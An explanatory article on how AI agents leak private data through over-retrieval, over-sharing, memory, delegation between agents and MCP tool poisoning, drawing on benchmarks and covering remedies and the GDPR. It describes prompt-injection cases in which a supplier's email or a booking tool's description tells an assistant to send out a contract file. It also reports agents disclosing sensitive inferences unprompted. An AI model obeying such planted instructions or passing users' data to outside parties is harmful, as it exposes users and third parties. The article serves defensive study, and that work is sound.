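# How AI agents leak data: over-sharing, hidden instructions and MCP tool poisoning

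## How an AI agent handles data, and who can make it leak

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading what they return. A tool can be any software the model can operate through text, such as a mailbox search, a file store, a database or a room-booking service. Agents became useful for everyday work when companies connected them to the places where people keep private data, but the data can also leak through those connections.

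A trust boundary is a point where data passes to a party with different interests, duties or controls. An export is any transfer from the agent to a party outside the user's own boundary. Most exports are harmless, and many are the purpose of the task. A leak is an export of data that the user had no reason to give that party. It can happen without an attacker, when the agent retrieves or sends more than the task requires. It can also happen when the agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in something it read. Both kinds of leak can put the same confidential file in the same wrong inbox, but they have different causes and largely different remedies.

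Suppose an office assistant can read and send its user's email, open the company's files and use a room-booking tool run by an outside firm. The user asks it to send a supplier the one-page agenda for Thursday's meeting. The assistant may attach the whole contract thread because the agenda came up there, including colleagues' comments on the most they would pay. It may open the supplier's latest email and follow an instruction for AI assistants to send the contract file. Or it may follow a similar instruction in the booking firm's description of its tool, even though this task involves no booking.

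### The agent loop

The assistant works through a cycle:

1. The user states a request.
2. The host application, which is the program on the user's screen, assembles the context. This is all the text the model reads at a given step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the request, descriptions of the available tools, earlier results and any stored memory.
3. The model picks a tool, here the file search.
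4. The model writes the arguments, the values that go into the tool's fields. For a file search these might be the words "agenda Thursday".
5. Software outside the model executes the call.
6. The host adds the result to the context, and the cycle resumes at step 3 until the model writes an answer to the user in place of another tool call.

The agenda task needs about three rounds: find the file, look up the supplier's address, and send the email. Data comes in at step 6 and goes out at step 5, but the arguments the model writes at step 4 determine what goes out. Anything in the context then can end up in those arguments. Unless the host trims the context, a contract thread that arrived in the second round is still there in the third, when the model writes the email.

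Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, a paper on cutting down what agents send to tools, draw a trust boundary between steps 4 and 5. They class it as semi-trusted because whoever runs the agent chose the tool, but the tool's operator is a separate organisation with its own data policies. Citing earlier work, they say that one request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, includes an example of how this happens. The user types only a few words about an international trip, and the assistant works out the user's location, the local time and the nearest international airport, then looks up visa requirements and flights. Li and Xu draw another boundary where an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, since the user agreed only to the practices of the first.

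### MCP, and who writes what the model reads

An agent needs an agreed way to learn which tools exist and how to call them. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of model and data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaced those connectors with one message format. Anthropic reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP's software kits have more than 400 million monthly downloads, a fourfold rise within the year.

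Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in the standard. The host is the application the user runs. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The host creates one client for each server to carry messages between the host and that server. The office assistant therefore has one host, three clients and three servers. In this example, the employer runs the email and file servers, and the booking firm runs the third.

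Two messages matter most for data. A client sends `tools/list` to request a list of the tools a server offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally lists the parameters the tool accepts, often with a short description of each. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool name and the arguments that the model wrote, and the server returns a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with one parameter, `location`, described as "City name or zip code". The model fills in "New York" and gets back a few lines of text with the temperature.

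All of this reaches the model as text in one context, and several parties have had a hand in it.

| Text in the context | Who writes it | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer of the host application | Standing instructions on tone and permitted actions |
| Request | User | "Send the supplier the agenda for Thursday" |
| Tool names, descriptions, parameter descriptions | Operator of each server | The booking firm's account of its own tool |
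| Earlier tool calls | Model | Search words, the draft email |
| Tool results | Server, often passing on other people's text | The agenda, the contract thread, the supplier's latest email |
| Memory | Host or model, drawing on any of the rows above | Notes from last month's meeting |

People the user has never met can write the tool descriptions and much of the tool results. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) divide the text a server supplies into three parts by when it affects the model. The tool description affects planning, the parameter descriptions affect how the model writes arguments, and the response affects what the model does next. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the description field has no limit on length or content.

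Sources disagree on whether MCP requires this text to be shown to the model. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that the specification requires a host to give the model the name, description and schema of every available tool. But MCP's maintainers write in its documentation that it "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" or how they manage the context. This makes little practical difference, because the software gives the model the descriptions anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli audited the code of twelve frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) and found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of them. So the booking firm's text is typically in the assistant's context as soon as the host has loaded the tool list, even if the user never books a room.

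Under the principles in MCP's architecture document, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. This stops the booking firm from opening the mailbox, but the model can still copy a line from the mailbox into a booking request, because the data from all three servers is in its context. The NSA guidance warns that servers with no direct connection to one another can still receive information that the client shares freely. A server can also respond to a call by requesting further input, such as the user's GitHub name, instead of returning a result. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

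The July 2026 revision of MCP passes slightly more data through the model's context. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), it removed sessions and the opening handshake, so security papers on earlier versions don't reflect the current protocol. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished booking, now returns an identifier as ordinary text, and the model copies it into the next call. Copying values from results into later arguments is therefore normal, and a monitor cannot treat it alone as a sign of trouble.

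The MCP specification's protections against leaks are mostly advice to the host. Clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and "should" show the arguments before a call goes out, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a product can conform to MCP without doing either. The NSA quotes the MCP documentation to the same effect: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

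### Over-retrieval and over-sharing

To call data "too much" is to compare it with what the job needs. Four sets make the comparison exact. Let *T* be the data the task needs and *R* the data the agent retrieves. For each recipient *d*, let *N_d* be the data that *d* needs for its part of the task and *S_d* the data that the agent sends to *d*. Then:

```
over-retrieval         =  R − T
over-sharing with d    =  S_d − N_d
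```

The minus sign removes from the left-hand set anything that is also in the right-hand set. For the agenda task, *T* contains the agenda and the supplier's email address. If the assistant finds the agenda by loading the whole contract thread, *R* also contains the rest of the thread, which is the over-retrieval. The supplier needs only the agenda, so if the assistant sends it the whole thread, the rest of the thread is also over-sharing. The booking firm has no part in the task, so its *N_d* is empty and any user data in a call to its tool is over-sharing.

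An agent can over-share without over-retrieving. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a room at a time when four colleagues are free. The assistant has to read all four calendars, so they belong to *T*. The booking firm needs only a time and a headcount. If the assistant also sends the colleagues' names and the reason one of them is away on Friday, it has over-shared. An agent can also over-share without retrieving anything. In one of Li and Xu's test tasks, the user wanted an email asking a manager for a day off, and all three models tested included the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs", a detail from the user's own request.

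An agent can also over-retrieve and then send nothing. That may do no harm, but the model could still use the surplus in the next argument it writes, and an attacker who later gets an instruction to the model could try to extract it. If the model runs on another company's servers, the host also sends that company the context at each step, so the company is another recipient *d*, possibly without the user realizing it. Li and Xu leave malicious model providers out of their threat model. That is reasonable for a firm that has a contract with its provider, but it assumes the provider can be trusted, which the loop itself does not ensure.

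The set notation depends on how finely the data is divided into items, and it does not show what a recipient can infer from them. In Li and Xu's opening example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office at a named cancer centre. The weather service needs a city, but the agent sends the centre's name and street address. Both are locations, so the sets show the excess only if "New York" and the full address count as different items. The centre's name also reveals a probable diagnosis, which a list of items sent would leave out because it appears nowhere in the text.

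The other difficulty is deciding what belongs in *N_d*. Li and Xu labeled the necessary and unnecessary data for each of their 20 test tasks in advance. A working agent has no such labels, and users sometimes want to send the whole thread.

### Who can make an agent leak

An AI agent can leak data without anyone attacking it. In an experiment with ordinary instructions and no attacker, Li and Xu found unnecessary sensitive data in more than four out of five tool calls by each of three models released in 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's risks by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), classifies such cases as safety problems and reserves the word "security" for deliberate attacks. Its example of accidental leakage is a tool with overly broad permissions that brings sensitive data into the model's context or into logs. Faults in the surrounding software can also leak data.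 In a scenario from Microsoft's *MCP10*, a page of guidance for the company's Azure cloud, two customers share one MCP server. A flaw in session handling attaches the first company's sales pipeline to the other company's session, and an employee there receives it in reply to an unrelated question.

A tool operator can profit from all this without breaking the protocol's rules. Li and Xu call an operator semi-honest if its tool works correctly but it logs and analyses the arguments for profiling, resale or surveillance. Such an operator controls nothing the model reads except an accurate description of the tool, but it does control what happens to the data afterwards, which the user cannot see. If the office assistant writes "Contract renewal, final price talks" in the title field of a booking, the booking firm can keep that text for as long as it likes.

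A party that sees several tool calls can combine them to learn more than the recipient of any single call. One call may carry a meeting title, another a list of attendees, and a third an address. Li and Xu call such a party a multi-tool aggregator and measure its reach within a single session. They also count network observers that run none of the tools, such as the operator of a corporate proxy or gateway that decrypts traffic. In MCP, a server's developer can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a message header, where intermediaries can read it. MCP's maintainers tell developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data this way.

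The remaining adversaries write text for the model to read. Someone who writes outside content, such as the supplier in the office example or anyone else who can email the user, needs no account, code or relationship with the user. Shen and colleagues say more broadly that anyone who controls text the model reads can influence what the agent does without touching the application's code. But these adversaries cannot make the agent open the email, may not know which tools it has, and gain nothing unless an export reaches a place they can read.

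The operator of a malicious MCP server is in a stronger position, because one installation lets them both instruct the model and receive the stolen data. In Shaikh and Montaruli's threat model, this attacker controls the tool descriptions, parameter descriptions and responses, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's messages, the framework's code or the model. The attacker also receives the arguments of every call to the server. The user must first install the server or copy a configuration file that includes it. Gaire and colleagues describe several ways a user can end up with a malicious server: a developer may publish a deceptive one or change an honest-looking one after installation, or an outsider may tamper with an installer or an update.

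It is harder to say how common such servers are. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that their threat model is realistic by citing a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, 40.55 per cent of which had no authentication. That is evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't measure how many servers are run with bad intent.

### Willison's three conditions

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traced the attacks to a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could send data out. By exposure to untrusted content, he means any way for text or images controlled by an attacker to reach the model. He argues that this combination lets an attacker steal the data because models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell who they came from.

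The attack needs private data worth taking, untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the model, and outside communication to send the data out. The office assistant already meets all three conditions through its mailbox alone, which holds private data, receives text from strangers and sends messages. Willison's example of a single tool that meets all three is GitHub's official MCP server. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could expose what it had read.

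Willison lists similar exploits against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and a dozen or so other products between April 2023 and June 2025. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by removing the third condition, the route by which the data left. He argues that MCP weakens this remedy because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources, so no single vendor controls the combination. This part of his argument has held up well, but whether an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent, as he claims, now depends heavily on the model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned MCP tools, the most and least susceptible models differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

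Over-sharing needs only private data and outside communication. A thief also needs untrusted content to get an instruction to the model, but in the thread case nobody instructs the model to do anything wrong. It has the contract thread in its context when it writes an email, and it includes too much. An employer could therefore block all outside text, including web pages, supplier emails and third-party tool descriptions, and the assistant could still send the contract thread out with the agenda. The model may not even have to look up the private data. In Li and Xu's tasks, the sensitive details were already in the user's request. Over-retrieval needs only access to private data, and it becomes an export once the surplus goes to a tool, a person or an outside model provider.

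### The OWASP categories

Security teams often classify flaws using lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Three entries in OWASP's *MCP Top 10* cover these failures. As of late 2026, the list is in beta release and pilot testing, the third of five phases, and its entry names are not settled. On OWASP's project page, MCP06 is titled "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads", while Microsoft's *MCP06* is titled "Intent Flow Subversion".

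The booking tool's description falls under MCP03, Tool Poisoning. OWASP defines this as an adversary compromising tools, plugins or their outputs to manipulate the model, which is broader than the original meaning. Shaikh and Montaruli recount that when the security company Invariant Labs disclosed the attack in April 2025, the term meant instructions hidden in the description field. The narrower meaning, limited to a tool's metadata, is more useful because descriptions reach the model before any task begins, while results arrive only after a call.

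The supplier's email belongs under MCP06. OWASP compares this risk to classic injection attacks on websites and databases, with the model as the interpreter and text as the payload. MCP06 is hard to separate from MCP03, since an email reaches the model as a tool's output. A workable distinction is that MCP03 applies when the attacker has compromised the tool, and MCP06 when the attacker has only written something that an uncompromised tool passes on.

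MCP10, Context Injection & Over-Sharing, is the nearest entry for the contract thread, but it fits poorly. OWASP describes context that is shared, persistent or too loosely scoped, so that information from one task, user or agent is exposed to another. In its guidance, Microsoft treats this as a problem of keeping customers apart, and most of the remedies are separate storage keys, short retention times and isolated networks. None of these would keep the thread from the supplier, because it belongs to the same user, is in the same session, and is sent through a tool that the user allowed the assistant to use.

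## Retrieving more data than the task needs

The contract thread was in the assistant's context because a search for the agenda returned it. Most privacy tests of agents check only what the agent sends, so they would not record this retrieval. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval itself. It used 1,182 test cases, each with a minimum scope, meaning the files, fields and dates the task needs, and checked every tool result for personal data outside that scope. No case involved an attacker, and every task could be completed within its scope. All ten agents retrieved personal data outside the scope, at rates ranging from 7 per cent of cases (Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model) to 52 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4).

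Among the ten agents, those that finished more tasks also tended to over-retrieve more (rank correlation 0.82). But GPT-5.1 finished almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-retrieved in only 21 per cent of cases, so a capable agent doesn't have to retrieve more data than the task needs. These rates don't carry over directly to everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built each case around one kind of excess and the newest models they tested date from late 2025.

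### Where the excess comes from

An agent's credential sets the outer limit on what it can retrieve. Agents usually access accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application access without sharing a password. The application receives a token that it sends with each request, and the token carries scopes, the named permissions the user approved. A scope covers a type of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make transfers but cannot restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. Similarly, a scope for reading mail typically gives access to the whole mailbox.

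*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Choosing narrow permissions is also hard. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the scopes that Google publishes for 517 of its programming interfaces. Where an operation lists several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. The paper also describes a Microsoft task that either of two permissions would cover. Neither permission contains the other, so the task has no single smallest permission. OWASP's list adds that permissions meant to be temporary often expand over time.

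Within those permissions, a tool may return a whole record when the agent needs one field. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent that needs one vital sign also receives the patient's national ID and home address. The agent can also be at fault. In the cases about record fields, it could request specific fields or all of them, and the researchers had checked that the specific fields were enough.

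A broad search has the same effect across many records. An agent looking for today's readings might load the full history, or open a staff roster stored beside the file it wants. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents would open files with explicit warnings in their names not to read them.

Memory adds data to an agent's context that no tool call in the current task fetched. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep memories across conversations, and assistants commonly place them in the system prompt. The memories are therefore in the context before the user asks for anything. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a benchmark, CIMemories, that pairs invented user profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, and labels the facts that would be inappropriate to share in each. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via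 Structured Memory* (2026) cites CIMemories violation rates of up to 69 per cent on frontier models, counted fact by fact. These leaks happen without an attacker, although attackers can also plant text in memory.

When one agent serves several people, its memory can also leak one person's data to another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant, shared by a research group, that stores one member's crystallography methods and then reveals that member's unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group has been doing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training, since most models are trained to talk with one user at a time, not to track who may know what. It cites a leakage rate of roughly 40 per cent in summaries of multi-party meetings, even when the prompt contained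 explicit privacy instructions. The software that runs the model can also expose users' data. Gaire and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers recovered large portions of other people's queries from servers that reuse cached computation between users.

### Full histories passed to a second agent

When an agent delegates part of a job, the easiest way to brief the second agent is to pass on everything it has. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much unneeded data agents share this way. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, half of them without an attacker. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs three of them. Five models released in 2024 each ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

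| Where an unneeded field appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | n/a | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | n/a | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced the data exposed in final answers but increased total exposure. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain some of the improvement in the answers. In 41.7 per cent of the two-agent runs, the internal channels exposed data but the final answer did not. An audit of final answers would miss these runs, which make up about 61 per cent of the runs with any exposure. The paper describes the 41.7 per cent as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

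Most of this leakage does not send data outside the company. If one company runs both agents, the messages between them stay inside it. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they mainly measure violations of a data-minimisation policy, which raise the risk of a real breach later. If another firm runs the second agent, the same message does export data.

The size of the effect without an attacker is uncertain. In the main experiment, messages between agents carried unneeded data in 69.3 per cent of the runs without an attack, close to the rates with one. In separate tests of four popular agent frameworks, also without an attack, the figure was 28 to 35 per cent. The paper attributes the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but they can't explain it, because the 69.3 per cent comes from runs without an attack. The finding that messages expose more than answers is better supported.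 It held for all five models, with exposure rates in messages from 28.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2 per cent for Mistral Large.

### What limits on retrieval can guarantee

An agent working normally can disclose only what is in its context and what it infers from that. The assistant cannot attach the contract thread by mistake if it never loads that thread. Narrow searches therefore limit accidental leaks, but a hijacked agent, meaning one that follows an attacker's instructions, can make further calls and fetch anything its permissions allow.

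Suppose the office assistant's credential covers 38,000 emails and 12,000 files, but the agenda task needs only two items, the agenda and the supplier's address. A broad search returns both, along with the 62 messages in the contract thread. A narrower credential would cover only a meetings folder of 30 files and one address lookup.

| Set-up (invented numbers) | Items a normal run can disclose | Items a hijacked run can fetch |
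|---|---|---|
| Whole-account credential, broad search | 64 | 50,000 |
| Whole-account credential, narrow search | 2 | 50,000 |
| Meetings-folder credential, narrow search | 2 | 31 |

The narrow search removes almost all of the accidental exposure but does nothing to limit the attack. The narrow credential cuts the number of items an attacker can reach from 50,000 to 31. These figures are maximums, and an attack may expose far fewer items. The counts also don't reflect how sensitive each item is, so if someone saved the contract in the meetings folder, the most damaging document is still among the 31.

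An agent's access can also expand during a task, because a file it is allowed to read could contain a password or a link that opens another data store. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with a related gap, in which a permitted call returns a new resource that nobody considered when granting the permission. The agent is limited to the 31 items only if none of them gives access to anything else.

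### Disclosure by combination

Limiting retrieval to what the task needs doesn't stop an agent from inferring private facts from the data it retrieves. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a matching lunch, and the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor. The user's search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant combines these and writes in the report, which goes to the user's manager, that the user may be looking for another job. A retrieval limit should exclude the search history, which an expense report doesn't need. But the charge, the lunch and the guest's name may all belong on the form, so the assistant could still retrieve them.

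Qiao and colleagues define the risk as arising when a conclusion is sensitive and two or more tool results together support it, but no single result does. The agent can therefore disclose something the task did not require even when *R* − *T*, in the earlier set notation, is empty.

Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 synthetic cases. For each case, the researchers split a sensitive conclusion into two to five fragments and placed each fragment in a tool result that also held information the task needed. The model chose from six tools, read stored results from the ones it had chosen, and wrote an answer. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average. Their answers stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent of cases, ranging from 86.4 to 90.6 per cent across models. The rate rose from 78.7 per cent when the conclusion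 was split across two tool results to 93.4 per cent when it was split across five. Figures quoted from earlier versions can differ. For example, El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 180 scenarios.

The rate is high partly because every test case contains a secret to uncover, and Qiao and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how often this happens in real use. The score also doesn't account for who reads the answer, although a conclusion about the user does less harm in a reply to that user than in a report to a manager. The test does show that models rarely withhold a conclusion they can draw.

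Attempts to reduce this leakage had limited success. Switching on reasoning, in which a model works through the problem in extra text before answering, lowered leakage from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent across the four models tested. The best privacy prompt lowered it further, to 69.8 per cent, but task completion fell from 97.9 to 94.2 per cent. Qiao and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3-32B to prefer answers that left the conclusion out. On a separate set of 500 cases, its leakage fell from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent and its task completion fell by 1.4 percentage points.

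### Remedies and their costs

**Task-specific credentials** lower the ceiling on an attack. For the agenda task they could work like this:

1. Before the model reads any outside text, the host works out what the request needs, here the meetings folder and one address.
2. An authorisation server issues a token that names those permissions, the server that may accept it, and an expiry time a few minutes away.
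3. The file server checks every call against the token and refuses anything else.
4. The token expires, whether or not the task is finished.

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, which already has extensions for tying a token to one server and describing a permitted action in detail. Working out what the request needs is harder. *Authorization Architectures* warns that this can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may call for more than the user intended. If the agenda is in a different folder, the call fails and the assistant has to ask the user for more access. Asking at every call would bring back the step-by-step confirmations that delegation was meant to avoid. Refusals also come late. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that agents get no signal about privilege while planning, and often choose a more powerful tool than the step requires.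 Nobody has settled how to measure these drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures* proposes counting false denials, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

**Field-level queries** limit the data each permitted call returns. The agent names the fields it wants, and the server returns only those. Zhang and colleagues found that privacy instructions in the prompt removed only a small fraction of the over-retrieval, so the server has to enforce the limit. If the agent leaves out a field it needs, it must call again.

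**Separate contexts** stop data moving between users or tasks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a shared memory returned other users' entries. Splitting the memory by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership after the search could each prevent this. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) separates context and tool results by user, as well as memory. Keeping a user's medical history out of their own loan application also requires a fresh context for each task, so the user has to repeat preferences and the agent has to repeat lookups.

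**Expiring memory** limits how long surplus data stays available. In *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, Navaie gives the example of a home-energy assistant that plans one week at a time. Its working memory lasts for that week, and every plan, cache and log carries the same run number, so one command can delete them all. A minimal audit record has its own expiry date. Navaie argues that the assistant would work just as well with these limits but gives no measurements. If data expires too early, the assistant has to fetch it again or the user has to explain it again.

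**Filtering between agents** reduced data exposure in one test but also lowered task success. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masked unneeded fields in messages and shared memory. Across 120 scenarios, internal exposure fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, and task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. In another 50 scenarios, they banned all sharing of sensitive data between agents, and success fell to between 35 and 65 per cent. The filter used the benchmark's own list of needed fields, which a deployed system would have to infer.

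**A separate minimiser** uses a second model to predict which of the user's data the task needs. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), from Google, introduced an early version. The minimiser reads the user's task and data, then passes only the data it selects to another model, which talks to the outside party. The minimiser never receives what the outside party writes, so a false story can extract only data that the minimiser has already released. If the outside party has a good reason to want more, the user decides whether to share it.

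The researchers tested the design on invented profiles with questions about single facts, such as a user's age or medication. In the attack, the outside party made up a situation that seemed to justify disclosure. With Gemini Ultra and no minimiser, the agent withheld 94 per cent of private facts before the attack and 45 per cent under it. With the minimiser, it withheld 97 per cent under the same attack. But the minimiser also left out some facts the agent needed. Even without an attack, the share of appropriate questions answered correctly fell from 98.9 to 88.7 per cent.

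The result depended on the minimiser knowing the specific task. When it knew only the general domain, such as "health", the average share withheld fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent in a test without attacks. The design also relies on the user's stored data being trustworthy. That holds for a list of profile fields, but not for a mailbox, where a stranger's email could contain instructions to the minimiser.

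### The GDPR's rules on purpose and minimisation

In the European Union, over-retrieval can break the law before any data leaves. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). The data must also be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes (data minimisation). The GDPR counts retrieval and consultation as processing, so both rules apply to any personal data in the contract thread as soon as the assistant loads it. The employer is responsible for complying because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

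In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber interprets these rules as a company lawyer, not as a regulator. She argues that organisations should assess each field an agent can reach before deployment and record why the agent needs it. For example, a procurement agent may need a supplier's risk score but not the full litigation files. She also recommends short retention periods, often around 30 days, and warns that an agent that drifts beyond its stated purpose can change the legal basis for the processing.

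This approach suits an agent with one job better than a general office assistant, which gets a new purpose with every request. If the employer states the purpose as "helping staff with their work", almost any file could count as relevant. Stating a purpose for each task is more precise, but the employer then needs task-specific credentials or a minimiser to hold the agent to it. Delegation also creates a risk of unnecessary sharing between a company's own agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that such sharing may already breach the GDPR, but they regard the legal status of messages between agents as an open question.

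## Sending more data than the recipient needs

Once private data is in the context, the model decides how much of it to send each time it writes a tool's arguments. The tool's schema restricts some fields, such as dates, but a field called "notes" or "message" accepts any text, and the schema rarely indicates how much detail the recipient needs.

### How extra data gets into the arguments

Li and Xu identify free-text fields, such as search queries, descriptions and notes, as the main route for over-sharing. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents that operate websites, found a similar pattern. At least one of the models tested leaked private details in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

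A tool may also have optional fields. In one of Li and Xu's tests, the user asked about the weather for a cardiology appointment. The model put "cardiology appointment at 2pm" in a context field, though the weather service did not need it. Li and Xu attribute this to training models to be helpful, which pushes them to include any context that might be useful. This is plausible, since a missing detail can make a task fail and an extra one rarely does. However, they infer it from the models' behaviour and did not test different kinds of training.

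The user's wording can make over-sharing more likely. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of ordinary request that tend to produce leaks. If the user asks for a self-contained briefing, the agent copies more of the source. If the user asks for the source's exact words, the quote includes any sensitive facts in that passage. A request for a reusable template can leave one person's details in a document meant for many people.

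Agents also send items stored next to the ones the recipient needs. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, give the example of a user who wants to send a colleague the office supplies from a shared shopping list. The agent sends the user's personal shopping too. To test whether screen layout caused the leaks, they gave agents only a text version of the page. Leakage did not change detectably, which suggests that the agents struggled to select the right items from a large amount of mixed content, however it was displayed.

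### Identifiers and implied facts

Some of the unneeded data consists of identifiers, such as bank account or Social Security numbers, which software can often recognise by their format. Other text reveals a fact without stating it, as the cancer centre's name did in Li and Xu's weather example. A search for an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting near a home address reveals where the user lives and suggests an addiction. When Li and Xu had three models schedule couples counselling, all three put "Couples Counseling" and the therapist's name in the event title, where "Appointment" would have been enough.

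Leaving out the user's name does little to protect an implied fact if the recipient already knows who the user is. A calendar provider knows whose calendar it stores, so it can link a counselling session to that person even if the title doesn't name them.

Recent models protect obvious identifiers much better than they protect other personal details. Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents and found average leakage rates of 17.1 per cent for credit-card information and 29.4 per cent for Social Security numbers, but 76.5 per cent for booking details and 84.7 per cent for personal preferences. The rates for bookings and preferences don't directly measure how often agents leak implied facts, since a document may state these details openly. The results suggest that the models respond more to how sensitive a type of data usually looks than to whether this recipient should have it.

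### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that starts from who receives information and in what setting. Under this theory, people share information in a particular social context, which has norms about where the information may go next. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient would expect a physician to receive but not a bank loan officer.

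*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a data flow by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the data is about), the type of data, and the transmission principle (the method or conditions of the transfer). Suppose a user's assistant sends two people the sentence "I have had severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs."

| Element | Message to a manager | Message to a doctor |
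|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the assistant | The user, through the assistant |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type of data | Mental-health symptoms and their cause | Mental-health symptoms and their cause |
| Recipient | The person who approves leave | The person who provides treatment |
| Transmission principle | To arrange a day off | In medical confidence, to get treatment |

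The first three rows are identical, so a filter that looks only for health data would treat both messages the same way. It would either let the symptoms reach the manager or keep them from the doctor. Contextual integrity distinguishes the two cases because the doctor needs the symptoms, while the manager needs only the date.

Changing a single element, such as the source of the information, can change whether a disclosure is acceptable. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an assistant helping John write to his manager should not mention that he is talking to other companies about a job, which it learned from his private calendar. The disclosure would be acceptable if the information came from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

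Contextual integrity helps determine what belongs in *N_d*, the data that recipient *d* needs, but it also permits unnecessary disclosures that are normal, such as telling a colleague about a holiday. AgentDAM, by contrast, counts a leak when an agent uses sensitive data that the task does not require. In *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, a talk on AgentDAM, Chaudhuri says an agent should use a Social Security number to file taxes but not to file expense claims. Leakage rates from tests that use different standards therefore measure somewhat different things.

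### When norms conflict or the user wants to disclose

The user may want the manager to know about the panic attacks, perhaps to explain some recent absences. If so, an assistant that removes the sentence changes the message the user wanted to send. Li and Xu labelled the detail unnecessary in their day-off task, but a real assistant would have to work out whether the user meant it as background or as part of the email. It could ask, but that would interrupt the user again.

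The user's wishes carry less weight when the data is about someone else. The user may want to tell the manager about a colleague's panic attacks, but the colleague has not agreed to share that information.

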